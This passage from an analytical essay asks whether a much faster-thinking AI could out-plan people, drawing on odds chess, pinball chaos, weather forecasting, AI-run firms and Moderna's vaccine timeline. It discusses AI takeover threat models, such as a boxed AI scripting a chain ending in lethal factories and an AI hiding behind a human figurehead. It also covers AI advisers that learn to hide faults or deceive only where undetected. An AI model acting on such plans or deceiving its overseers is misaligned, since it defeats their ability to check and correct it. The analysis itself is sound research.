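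Stronger opponents and larger handicaps followed. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost heavily to Leela at knight odds and less heavily at rook odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public contest on the chess site Lichess in which Leela gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. The contest offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 games.

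| Leela's handicap | Time per player | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | blitz | Nakamura | won 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | world top-50 grandmasters | 75% of 59 games |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Jerusalem players, average 2,166 | 71% of 31 games |
| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | various, three of them aged 12–13 | 50% of 5 games |
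| Queen for knight | mostly 3 minutes | mainly international masters | over 86% of 300 games |
| Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong | lost 14–20 |
| Queen | bullet | Nakamura | drawn match |

Most club players would resign at once if they lost a queen for a knight. Yet the only contestant to finish ahead was Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2,700, and even he had a losing record on his first day.

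The human's thinking time matters as much as the size of the handicap. Kaufman estimates that an international master needs an extra queen to play Leela on even terms at blitz, but only an extra rook in a long game. The long game gives the master 25 times as long to think, which is therefore worth about the difference between a queen and a rook. Small amounts of extra time count too. In the queen-for-knight contest, Leela performed over 100 points worse once players received an extra second per move. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so those seconds added over a minute to the original three minutes. Part of the drop may reflect practice, since most of the players had tried the faster games first.

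Leela won without taking longer than its opponents. In the Lichess contest it averaged between one and two seconds a move, and in Jerusalem it played at blitz speed in up to 12 games at once while the humans had an hour and a half. Because it examines a great many positions a second, these games don't show how much of its success came from speed and how much from judgement. But its improvement since 2024 came largely from better-trained networks and better search methods. A fast human-level mind would have more time to think but would not necessarily have Leela's judgement.

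### Where better play runs out

At rook odds, Leela starts in a lost position, so even perfect play would fail against an opponent who made no serious mistakes. In Jerusalem it kept the board complicated until its opponent overlooked something, then usually won as the opponent made further small errors. Lichess rates the accuracy of a player's moves by comparing them with an engine's choices. Everyone who beat Leela at rook odds scored at least 97%, and some who lost scored as high as 92%.

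It also helps to know what sort of mistakes to expect. An ordinary engine assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so in a lost position it has little reason to prefer one losing move to another. A Lichess player rated about 2,100 reported beating Stockfish 16 at rook odds on the first attempt. Kolby Mcgowan explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that Leela's special versions learn from games in which they start a piece down against a network trained to play like a human. They will also accept an even worse position, giving up a pawn or two, to keep the game difficult. Their success therefore depends on good information about human weaknesses, drawn from a very large number of human games. A planner facing an unfamiliar opponent would have much less of this information.

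The online results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of Leela's public games, describes the statistics as biased in Leela's favour, and people playing for fun may not try very hard. The Jerusalem event offered prize money and guarded against cheating, so its smaller set of games is more reliable.

Leela's nine defeats against the top-50 grandmasters also had no lasting consequences, because each game began with a fresh board. But someone planning a coup or a fraud cannot average the result over 59 attempts.

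### What chess leaves out

Chess players can see every piece on the board, and such complete information is a large advantage that a thinker seldom has in life. In a contest with secrets, a planner is in the position of Vinge's prisoner, and may have to take risks to learn what it cannot work out by thinking.

Chess preparation also stays useful because the rules are fixed. A losing opponent cannot enlarge the board, change how the pieces move or disconnect the computer. Companies and governments can make comparable changes, so a sound plan may become useless within days. A fast planner can revise the plan sooner than a human could, but only after learning of the change.

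Chess players also cannot recruit allies. In politics and business, a weak side may be able to get help, which could make a bad starting position easier to overcome than it is in chess. But several opponents may also combine against a side that looks dangerous.

Chess also understates the value of speed because the players take turns. A mind that chooses its move in a thousandth of the time still gets only one move before the opponent replies. Outside chess, it could sometimes act hundreds of times before anyone responded.

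## Pinball: how far ahead any thinker can predict

Anyone planning in the physical world has to start from measurements, which always contain some error, whereas a chess player knows exactly where every piece stands. Often the error does little harm. If a car's speedometer is wrong by 1%, a forecast of how far the car will travel in an hour is also wrong by 1%. In a chaotic system, however, a small error grows exponentially, multiplying by roughly the same factor in each interval of time, until the forecast is no better than a guess. This happens even if the laws governing the system involve no randomness.

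Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated how quickly this happens in a simplified pinball machine. He wrote the paper for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, to show that chaos limits any intelligence, however great.

### Twelve bounces

Heninger simplifies pinball to the three round disks near the top of the table, arranged in a triangle. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no energy when it bounces, so its speed stays constant. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. A real machine is harder to predict, so a limit on predicting the simplified game applies to real machines too.

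Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance apart, one where the ball really is and the other where the player believes it to be. They strike a disk of radius R at slightly different points. Because the disk is curved, its surface faces a slightly different way at each point, and for a nearly head-on hit the difference in angle is the gap divided by R. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the two paths separate at twice that angle. If the next disk is a distance L away, then by the time the balls reach it:

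new gap = (2L / R) × old gap

Heninger takes R as 2 cm and L as 5 cm, so each head-on bounce multiplies the error by five. Off-centre hits multiply it by more, reaching a factor of ten when the ball strikes 60 degrees from the head-on point.

Suppose the player knows the ball's position to within 10^-10 metres, about the diameter of an atom. Twelve bounces multiply that error by 5^12, or 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of the next disk may miss it completely.

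Heninger treats the size of an atom as a hard limit on precision, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the rule in quantum mechanics that nothing can have both an exact position and an exact velocity. This limit is too strict, because a rough calculation suggests that for an object as heavy as a steel pinball, the principle allows an error tens of millions of times smaller than an atom. But even that precision would extend the prediction by only about ten bounces, so his conclusion still holds.

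### What better measurement buys

The number of predictable bounces is log(acceptable error / initial error) / log 5. A thousandfold gain in precision therefore adds

log 1,000 / log 5 = about 4.3 bounces

If the player knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre, they can predict about three bounces before the error reaches 2 cm. With a thousand times the precision, they can predict between seven and eight bounces. If the precision improves by another factor of a thousand, which brings the initial error down to the size of an atom, they can predict just under 12.

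These gains come from better measurement, which faster thinking does not itself provide. Calculating the ball's path takes only school geometry, and an ordinary computer does it almost instantly. A mind with a thousand times as long to work would get the same answer, with the same error. Extra time is valuable in chess, where the position is known and the calculation is hard, but a pinball player lacks information. Heninger writes that this is "not a problem that is solvable by applying more cognitive effort".

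Thinking can improve predictions indirectly. Heninger grants that a superintelligence might predict better than people after eight bounces if it designed sharper cameras or more precise balls and boards. But someone has to build those, and the planner has to wait until they do. A planner can also average many measurements, but a thousandfold gain in precision takes a million independent measurements.

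### A day per decade

The weather is also chaotic, and forecasters have spent decades applying more and more computing to it. They test a forecast by how well its predicted departures from the historical average correlate with the real ones, and they call it useful if the correlation is above 60%. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that, on this measure, forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been improving by about a day per decade, so the six-day forecast of 2015 was as accurate as the five-day forecast of 2005. *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* (Simmons and Hollingsworth) had found a similar gain in the northern hemisphere over an earlier decade. According to the Irish Times' *Talking about the weather*, a one-week forecast is now about as good as a three-day forecast was in 1980.

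*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes half or more of the improvement in five fields, including weather prediction, to computing power, which grew by between 38% and 145% a year, depending on the field. At those rates, computing power increases a thousandfold in eight to 21 years. Over a period that long, weather forecasts came to reach only one or two days further ahead. Satellites and better methods account for part of that gain, so computing alone probably added less.

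The prediction horizon is how far ahead a forecast still beats a simple baseline such as the historical average. For the weather, the longest possible horizon is usually estimated at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 study of an early model of the global atmosphere, in which errors doubled every five days. The later estimates it collects are slightly longer. One study found that cutting the errors in today's initial conditions to a tenth would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In other simulations, the limit was 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics, and an average of many forecasts may still beat the baseline at 23 days.

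The atmosphere is in one way harder to predict than pinball. In pinball, each fivefold gain in precision may let a planner predict one more bounce. In the atmosphere, the smallest disturbances grow fastest, so an error about a single cloud doubles much sooner than an error about a whole storm system. Each further improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the last, and even nearly perfect instruments would leave a finite limit on how far ahead anyone could predict. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

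### Forecasts by AI

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models beat the best physics-based models on many common measures and need far less computing. But the AI models can still predict only so far ahead. In their tests, useful skill ended after 9.1 days for a model the researchers trained themselves and 9.3 days for the best version of Pangu-Weather, a well-known AI model.

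They also found that more detail can make a forecast worse. Pangu-Weather has versions that advance the weather in steps ranging from one hour to 24 hours. The one-hour version lost useful skill after only two days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that the coarser version leaves out the small, fast motions from which errors spread, but still learns their average effect on the large ones. A planner may therefore predict further ahead by leaving out detail. However, these models lack the butterfly effect and struggle with extremes that have no precedent in their training data, and those extremes may be what a planner most needs to know about.

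Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, another AI model, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions until the forecast matched the actual weather. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set that they adjusted over 32 days, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill until day 33.

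Some starting conditions lead to good forecasts a month ahead, at least in GraphCast. But the researchers found them by using the weather that followed, and they say that finding them in real time is an open question. When they gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21%, on the fourth day, which suggests that many of the adjustments were compensating for GraphCast's faults. And if GraphCast also lacks the butterfly effect, it is a poor test of how much the butterfly effect matters. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that two weeks is the exact limit, but it doesn't give a planner in the present a longer forecast.

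How far ahead anyone can predict also depends on what they want to know, so a plan that needs only a dry season can start much earlier than one that needs a particular day to be dry. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for dangerous weather, about a month for large-scale patterns and about a season for unusual features of the global circulation. Forecasters predicted the path of Hurricane Sandy eight days ahead in 2012, but they can predict the sea temperatures of an El Niño three or four months ahead.

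### Catching the ball

The main objection to Heninger's argument is that prediction and control are different tasks. He shows that nobody can predict a ball left to bounce between the disks, but good players avoid that part of the table. As he notes, professionals catch the ball on a flipper, hold it, and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so they need to predict only the next shot.

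Critics say this defeats Heninger's larger claim that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Professional players have such a strategy, and his 12-bounce limit on prediction does not cap their scores. One critic adds that the best players are limited mainly by fatigue, in which case a player who never tired could go on almost indefinitely. Someone who only wanted a high score could also open the machine and reprogram it, or move the ball with a magnet, despite the chaos.

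Going by Heninger's own numbers, the critics are right about skill at pinball. Suppose a player can locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it with a magnet just as precisely. If the player corrects its path after every bounce, the error never exceeds half a millimetre. With a correction every third bounce, the error reaches 12.5 mm, which is still less than the radius of a disk. With one every fourth bounce, it reaches 6 cm and the player loses the ball. A thousandfold gain in precision added only four bounces, whereas correcting often enough keeps the ball in play for as long as the player likes.

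Quick reactions now matter a great deal. At one metre per second, the ball crosses the 5 cm between disks in a twentieth of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, by which time the ball has bounced four times. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would have 50 subjective seconds to consider each bounce. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) acknowledges that an AI could outplay people by reacting faster or by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table. The camera and magnet would have to be as quick as the mind, as would the arm that has to catch Bostrom's teacup. A simple electronic controller without a human-level mind would do the job just as well.

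Engineers already control chaotic systems this way. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor would escape its magnetic field in a fraction of a second if nothing adjusted the field, and the systems that adjust it are fast but not especially sophisticated. To some extent, fast correction, good prediction and strong intervention can replace one another. Someone who can act early needs only a small push, because the error has had little time to grow. A small push can also have a large effect because chaotic systems are sensitive to small changes, which is also why long forecasts of them fail.

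### Does the argument prove too much?

Another objection is that the same reasoning would make humans powerless. Planning requires prediction, chaotic systems are common, and nobody can predict them for long. If that stopped a superintelligence from carrying out ambitious plans, it would stop people too. But people have travelled to the Moon and live through the winter in Antarctica. They manage this by finding the parts of the world regular enough to rely on, and by building things, such as heated huts, that work in almost any weather.

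A defender of the argument could answer that humans have already found most of the useful regularities, so a better planner would find little but chaos. There is no good evidence for this, and if it were true, human progress should be nearly over too. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks that chaos alone makes a powerful planner harmless. It does much less to show that a plan can be guaranteed to work. The Moon landings depended on navigators who measured the spacecraft's path and corrected it on the way, and the fact that they succeeded is no evidence that success was certain.

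### When control fails

Control lasts only as long as the controller stays in contact with the system. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust what they do every day as new uncertainty grew. In the pinball example, a player who loses sight of the ball for four bounces no longer knows where it is, however long they had controlled it before. One exception is a rigid pendulum, which will balance upside down without anyone watching it if its pivot vibrates fast enough. But the vibration must continue, and few systems can be stabilized this easily.

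Opponents make control even harder. If they observe and respond faster than the planner, they can cancel each push while it is small, and this takes less intelligence than finding a push that works. A thousandfold speed-up lets the planner respond faster than people who are improvising, but it gives no such advantage against a machine that reacts automatically, or when the planner has to wait days for news of what happened.

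Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random will win, draw and lose equally often against anyone who has to choose at the same moment, however long that opponent has prepared. But random choice doesn't protect a player against faster reactions. A robot hand built at the University of Tokyo wins every round because its high-speed camera sees which shape the human hand is starting to form, and the robot responds before the person can notice the delay. To prevent this, the human would have to hide the choice until the robot had committed itself, perhaps by having both players write their choices down.

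The counter-reply therefore shows that control has real limits, but it doesn't restore Heninger's larger conclusion. How well a fast planner does depends on whether it can see what is happening and act in time, and whether any opponent can do both sooner.

### Scripts and corrections

In some stories about dangerous AI, the AI fixes a whole series of actions in advance. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with tiny factories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this kind of plan ridiculous, because some event in the chain will depend on something chaotic. That seems right, and thinking faster does not solve the problem. A mind could check the plan for 1,000 subjective years and still lack the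 information needed to predict the twentieth link. People and firms may be just as hard to predict, whether or not they are chaotic in the strict sense.

A plan that its maker corrects along the way is much more promising. It has a goal and a rule for choosing the next action from the latest observations, so its maker needs to predict only as far as the next correction. Extra thinking time is useful here, though it would be wasted on a longer script. A fast mind can prepare responses to thousands of possible setbacks and work out a new one if something else happens.

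Such a plan can even carry a limited guarantee. In the magnet example, the ball will stay in play as long as the measurements are accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the magnet is strong enough and no correction comes late. Engineers prove similar results about control systems, always assuming that disturbances stay within certain bounds. The guarantee does not cover opponents, who have a strong incentive to break those bounds and could do so here by unplugging the magnet.

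Some steps also cannot be corrected afterwards. Once the ball has fallen between the flippers, quick reactions are useless. Similarly, a planner who has to reveal a plot to carry it out must predict beforehand how people will respond, and cannot undo the disclosure if the prediction is wrong.

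## A company run by an AI against one run by a person with AI advisers

A company's leader can correct a strategy as sales figures come in, but the strategy may take years to pay off, and nobody can forecast a market that far ahead. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical and creative fields, but they think the AI-run firm would have little advantage, if any.

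They chose this comparison because the rivals of an AI able to run a company would have powerful AI too. This matters for the offset test, since human defenders with equally fast machines could cancel most of a fast mind's advantage. The AI-run firm would keep only whatever it gains from not having a human in charge.

### Why a better strategist might gain little

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits once the work is finished. Examples include designing a bridge, writing a program and choosing shares to hold for a week. A plan to raise a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out. An AI with short-term goals may still act by itself, such as by driving a car or trading shares.

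They argue that AI could take control from people only if AIs with long-term goals were so much more useful in several important fields that anyone relying on AIs with short-term goals would fall far behind. They doubt this because processing more information helps less the further ahead one plans. An elaborate weather model easily beats a simple rule in the short term, but the advantage disappears once the weather becomes unpredictable. They expect markets and politics to be similar, since both involve many people who are hard to predict.

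An AI adviser would have to explain its proposals in terms its employer could check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive could instead follow a strategy with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after checking an enormous tree of moves and replies. The company's board would have to trust it for years. Barak and Edelman see almost no evidence that such strategies work outside games.

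AI Impacts thinks this argument makes an important point but needs correcting. Good rules of thumb for an unpredictable business can be very hard to find, so the skill needed for the best possible performance may not fall as the planning horizon lengthens. Instead, each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit. A fast mind could spend subjective centuries studying business history for better rules, and the argument does not show that it would find none.

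Another objection is that some things accumulate instead of drifting back to an average. Wealth and technology have grown for generations, so a planner can aim at more of both without predicting the path in detail. Barak answers that the future has a predictable part, which a simple rule captures about as well as a complicated one, and that the rest is noise. This is reasonable for someone who only forecasts, but a company's leader can also change the trend by building a factory or paying for research, and may choose such investments well or badly.

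One of Barak and Edelman's supporting arguments is weaker now than when they made it in late 2022. Reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding success, had then achieved little outside games, and they pointed out that long tasks seldom produce a reward to learn from. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 survives 50 steps. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a standard part of training, and AI agents can now complete much longer tasks, though these are still very short compared with a ten-year strategy.

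### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from Sweden, where the army used to test nearly every young man. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the results for men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later careers. The men took a written reasoning test, usually at 18, and received a cognitive score from one to nine. Psychologists then interviewed everyone who had scored five or more and gave them a leadership score on the same scale, based on traits such as perseverance and tolerance of stress. Both scores average a little over five.

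| Occupation in 2011 | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Average earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
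| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 | 513 |

Doctors, lawyers and academics all have higher cognitive scores than leaders, although the heads of large companies earn far more. In Barak and Edelman's view, leadership involves longer horizons than medicine or law. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the average. The heads of large companies average only about 0.85 standard deviations above it.

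That is too much to expect. Roughly 50,000 boys were born in Sweden each year, so 30 years of births would include about 1,500 in the top 0.1%. Sweden had 1,470 heads of large companies in 2011, so almost all of those 1,500 men would have had to go into management, leaving hardly any for medicine, science or law.

The scores also rise with the size of the job, from 5.8 to 6.7 as companies grow, and from 5.5 for unsuccessful candidates for local councils to 5.9 for councillors and 6.2 for mayors. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) found that chief executives' pay rose almost in a straight line with their cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height, with no sign that ability stops mattering near the top. But the correlations were fairly low. In an earlier version of the paper, Adams and colleagues estimated that these traits explain less than a quarter of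 the difference in pay between chief executives and the population.

Barak and Edelman's version of the table leaves out the leadership scores, on which the heads of large companies come first and academics last. A job that requires two abilities will usually go to people who are good at both, and few of them will be exceptional at either. If the two abilities were unrelated, only one person in 400 would be in the top 5% for both. AI Impacts notes that a trade-off between intelligence and charisma would explain the Swedish figures equally well. Science Norway, reporting on the work of Adams and colleagues, suggests that many of the smartest people may avoid leadership jobs because they don't think the money is worth the pressure and uncertainty.

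So the scores do not show that intelligence matters little for leadership, and they show even less about speed. Every man in the data thinks at roughly human speed, so comparing them cannot show what much faster thinking would add. A chief executive who thought 1,000 times faster would have years of subjective time each day to study the company.

Speed would probably help an AI leader most with reading. One critic of the essay estimated that Jeff Bezos could read perhaps 1,000 pages of company reports in a day if he did nothing else, and his staff would already have cut most of the detail from those reports. An AI leader working 1,000 times faster could read a million pages a day and go directly to the records. It might notice that two departments could help each other, or see a pattern in what customers buy that is missing from the summaries. A human leader could have AI advisers look for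 the same things, but would still have to rely on their summaries.

### What forecasters gain from more effort

Forecasting contests test the value of extra thought more directly, because the organisers can score every answer. Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on questions of middling difficulty, where effort helps most. He tells them not to waste time on questions that a rule of thumb can answer, or on those so unpredictable that even good statistical models do no better than chance.

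Tetlock's own studies give some idea of where that middle range lies. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, he reports that experts' accuracy on political and economic questions fell towards chance about five years ahead. In a later tournament he identified a small group of unusually good forecasters, whom he called superforecasters, who were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. They scored higher than about 80% of the population on intelligence tests, which is again well above average but not extraordinary.

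Teams of ordinary forecasters were also about 23% more accurate than individuals, and a roughly hour-long tutorial improved accuracy by around 10%. These results don't show how much a thousand years of deliberation would improve a forecast. A single fast mind would lack a team's variety of knowledge, but it could revise its forecast within seconds of any news, which no human team can do.

AI forecasters have improved quickly. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, an AI built by the British start-up Mantic came eighth, and an AI has since won one of the seasonal cups. These contests cover events over the next few months, so even a win is little evidence of who would make the better ten-year plan. A win does fit Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI will be strongest where results arrive soon. In the contest they describe between two firms, both firms can also consult the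 same AI forecaster.

### Long plans that pay off

A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one kind of elaborate long-term plan that gives it a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every kind. The objection is fair, since their argument cannot do that. They say they are making a claim about likelihood, and AI Impacts concludes that they show the gap in skill may be smaller than people expect, not that it is close to zero. But such a plan threatens the human-led firm only if the firm's AI advisers would miss it or could not explain it in time.

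Another reader was surprised to see science and engineering described as short-term work. In the 1980s the mathematician Richard Hamilton began a programme he hoped would prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. The programme's value was far from obvious until Grigori Perelman completed the proof about 20 years later. A good software engineer also plans a program's structure well before writing most of it. But many chief executives worry mainly about the next quarter, and many politicians about the next election.

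Barak and Edelman have a partial answer. Engineers can test whether a bridge will stand before anyone builds it, and mathematicians can check a proof as soon as it is complete, however long it took to find. On this view, the important difference is how early someone can check the work. That makes the definition easier to defend but weakens the Swedish comparison, which treats whole professions as having short or long horizons.

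A fast mind would have its greatest advantage in work such as mathematics, which involves almost no waiting. A chain of thought that took one person 20 years would take about a week at 1,000 times the speed. If a company's success depended on a discovery of that kind, speed could be decisive. But the human-led firm could put its own fast AI to work on the same problem, and its chief executive would not have to understand the proof to profit from it.

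### A shop run by Claude

Companies run entirely by AI are still rare, but Anthropic has tried the idea on a small scale. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a version of Claude in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Anthropic's messaging system, while people did the physical work.

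The shop lost money over its first month. Claude let customers talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and for a time told people to pay into an account that did not exist. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for about $15. A few minutes of sensible thought, without any long forecast, should have been enough to avoid these mistakes.

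A later phase used newer models and went much better. Anthropic also added a second AI as chief executive to keep the first one disciplined. The chief executive didn't help much, since it approved far more requests for lenient treatment of customers than it refused. A manager built on a similar model is likely to share its subordinate's weaknesses. Anthropic credited the improvement more to better tools and to procedures such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

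The experiment is poor evidence about what AI could manage in late 2026, because both phases used models that developers have since surpassed, and a shop in an AI company's office attracts customers who enjoy testing it. It does suggest that an AI can fail at business through poor judgement long before the limits of prediction matter. Extra speed would not have corrected that judgement and could have let the AI make more bad deals in a day.

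### What the human at the top costs

If AI systems become as good at running a company as a capable person, an AI-run firm could make decisions in minutes that take its human-run rival days or weeks. How much this speed matters depends on how quickly the market responds.

For example, suppose a human board takes two weeks to choose a strategy and the results take 26 weeks to appear. The human-led firm needs 28 weeks to try each strategy. An AI leader 1,000 times faster decides in about 20 minutes, so its firm needs about 26 weeks, only 7% less. If results appear after one week, however, the human-led firm takes three weeks per trial and the AI-run firm takes about one. In either case the AI could revise the strategy every day, but it would have no new information for most of those revisions.

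The human-led firm can avoid much of the delay by letting its AI make the quick decisions, such as daily prices, within limits that the chief executive sets. This is how Barak and Edelman expect firms to use AI. But as managers delegate more, they know less about what the company is doing. Eventually the chief executive may approve whatever the advisers propose, which would leave little practical difference between the two firms.

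Barak and Edelman reply that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, though discovering it took thousands of years. An AI adviser could therefore explain its conclusions to a much slower person. This works well for a program or a design, but less well for strategy, which by their own definition nobody can judge with confidence until the company has carried it out. A chief executive can check that a proposal makes sense and watch whether market share rises, but cannot check that a different proposal would have failed.

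AI advisers may also have reasons to mislead. Suppose a firm rewards an AI programmer for how well its software performs in the first hour after release. The AI might learn to write good software, or to hide faults from the people measuring it. If the firm later discovers the deception and trains the AI to stop, the AI may become honest, or it may learn to deceive only in ways the firm will never notice. In the second case, it would be guarding against discovery far in the future, even though the firm wanted only short-term work. One critic guessed a 40% chance of significant trouble of this kind if developers kept using 2022 methods.

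A defender of human-led firms can answer that companies already deal with dishonest employees. They divide up work and have some people check others, and they have good reason to be careful because they lose money on whatever they miss. AI could help too, with one system writing code while another searches it for faults. These precautions should catch a great deal, but they depend on the checkers being honest. If every system a firm uses has learned to hide the same kind of problem, adding more will not protect the person in charge.

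Chess is a discouraging precedent for human-AI teams. In the 1990s and 2000s, a human working with an engine could consistently beat an engine playing alone. But Barak and Edelman acknowledge that major tournaments for such teams seem to have died out since engines became much stronger, presumably because the human no longer contributes anything. They think business is different because it is less predictable. Unpredictability may limit how far ahead the AI can predict, but it does not give the human anything to add.

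A human leader may still help a company by earning other people's trust, which a human partner in chess doesn't need to do. Shareholders, customers and voters choose leaders partly because they believe those leaders share their interests, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would put blind faith in an AI. An AI-run firm might therefore struggle to raise money or win contracts even if its decisions were slightly better. This human advantage is fragile, because an AI could hire a person to act as the company's public head while making the decisions itself. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell whether a person or an AI ran the company.

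## Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine: days of design and eleven months of testing

A fast-thinking vaccine developer still has to wait for immune systems to respond and infections to occur, just as a fast-thinking chief executive has to wait for customers. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how long that wait can be. Scientists at the company and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) chose its final sequence about two days after the virus's genome became public in January 2020. They never changed it, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not authorise the vaccine for another eleven months.

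The vaccine gives cells messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making the spike protein on the surface of the virus. The cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to attack it. Designing such a vaccine mostly means choosing a genetic sequence, which people can do at a computer.

### Where the eleven months went

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
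| From published genome to final sequence | 11–13 January | 2 | thinking |
| Making the first batch | 13 January–7 February | 25 | manufacture |
| From first batch to first human dose | 7 February–16 March | 38 | quality tests, permission, recruitment |
| Early trials | 16 March–27 July | 133 | immune response, planning, manufacture |
| Large trial, up to the interim result | 27 July–16 November | 112 | recruitment, immune response, infections |
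| From interim result to application | 16–30 November | 14 | more infections, safety follow-up, analysis |
| From application to authorisation | 30 November–18 December | 18 | regulatory review |

The whole project took 342 days. The two days of design followed years of preparation. Moderna had worked on messenger RNA for a decade, and NIH scientists and their collaborators had learned from MERS, a related virus, that two small changes keep the spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. They learned this partly by experiment, so a faster mind could not have worked it out by thinking alone.

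Some of the later steps have a fixed length. The standard sterility test takes 14 days because laboratory staff have to wait to see whether anything grows. In the trials, each volunteer had a second injection 28 days after the first, and the full immune response took about two more weeks to develop. Researchers who thought faster would still have had to wait about six weeks after each volunteer's first injection.

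The 133 days of early trials were more flexible. Moderna tested several dose sizes in small groups, then began a trial of 600 people while the first trial was still running. It also had to make doses for 30,000 volunteers, agree on a plan with the FDA and prepare about 100 trial sites. Some of this work was thinking, but much of it involved negotiating with people who work at ordinary speed.

In the large trial, half the volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo, an injection with no active ingredient. Researchers then waited for people to catch Covid-19 in their daily lives. By the interim analysis, 95 had done so, 90 in the placebo group and five in the vaccine group. Since the groups were the same size:

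efficacy = 1 − 5/90 = about 94%

The wait for infections depends on how many people are at risk and how fast the virus is spreading:

days of waiting = infections needed / (volunteers at risk × daily infection rate)

The trial plan called for a first analysis at 53 infections. The epidemic grew so quickly in the autumn that the count had reached 95 by the time the independent monitors looked at the data. The worsening epidemic shortened the trial, and the researchers could not have done the same by thinking more.

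### What a faster team could have saved

If a team 1,000 times faster had sped up only the design, that step would have taken three minutes instead of two days, and the project would still have taken 340 days. A more generous estimate also speeds up the 18 days of review, which assumes the FDA's reviewers think 1,000 times faster too, and, as a guess, 40 days of planning and analysis elsewhere. That makes 60 days of thinking and 282 of waiting. By the duration formula, the project would then have taken 282 days and 86 minutes, about 1.2 times as fast as the real one.

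Money and overlapping stages saved far more time. The fastest new vaccine before 2020, against mumps, had taken about four years. Companies normally finish one stage before paying for the next, so that they don't build a production line for a vaccine that fails. In 2020, the US government committed nearly $1 billion to Moderna's development work and another $1.5 billion for 100 million doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so Moderna could manufacture doses during the trials. A planner of ordinary ability could see that the stages could overlap, but doing it required a funder willing to lose the money.

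More volunteers would have shortened the wait for infections, but for safety the FDA also wanted at least half the volunteers to have been followed for two months after their second injection. If all 30,000 had joined on the first day, they would have reached that point on 24 October, about a month earlier than half of them did. Moderna slowed recruitment in September to include more people from ethnic minorities.

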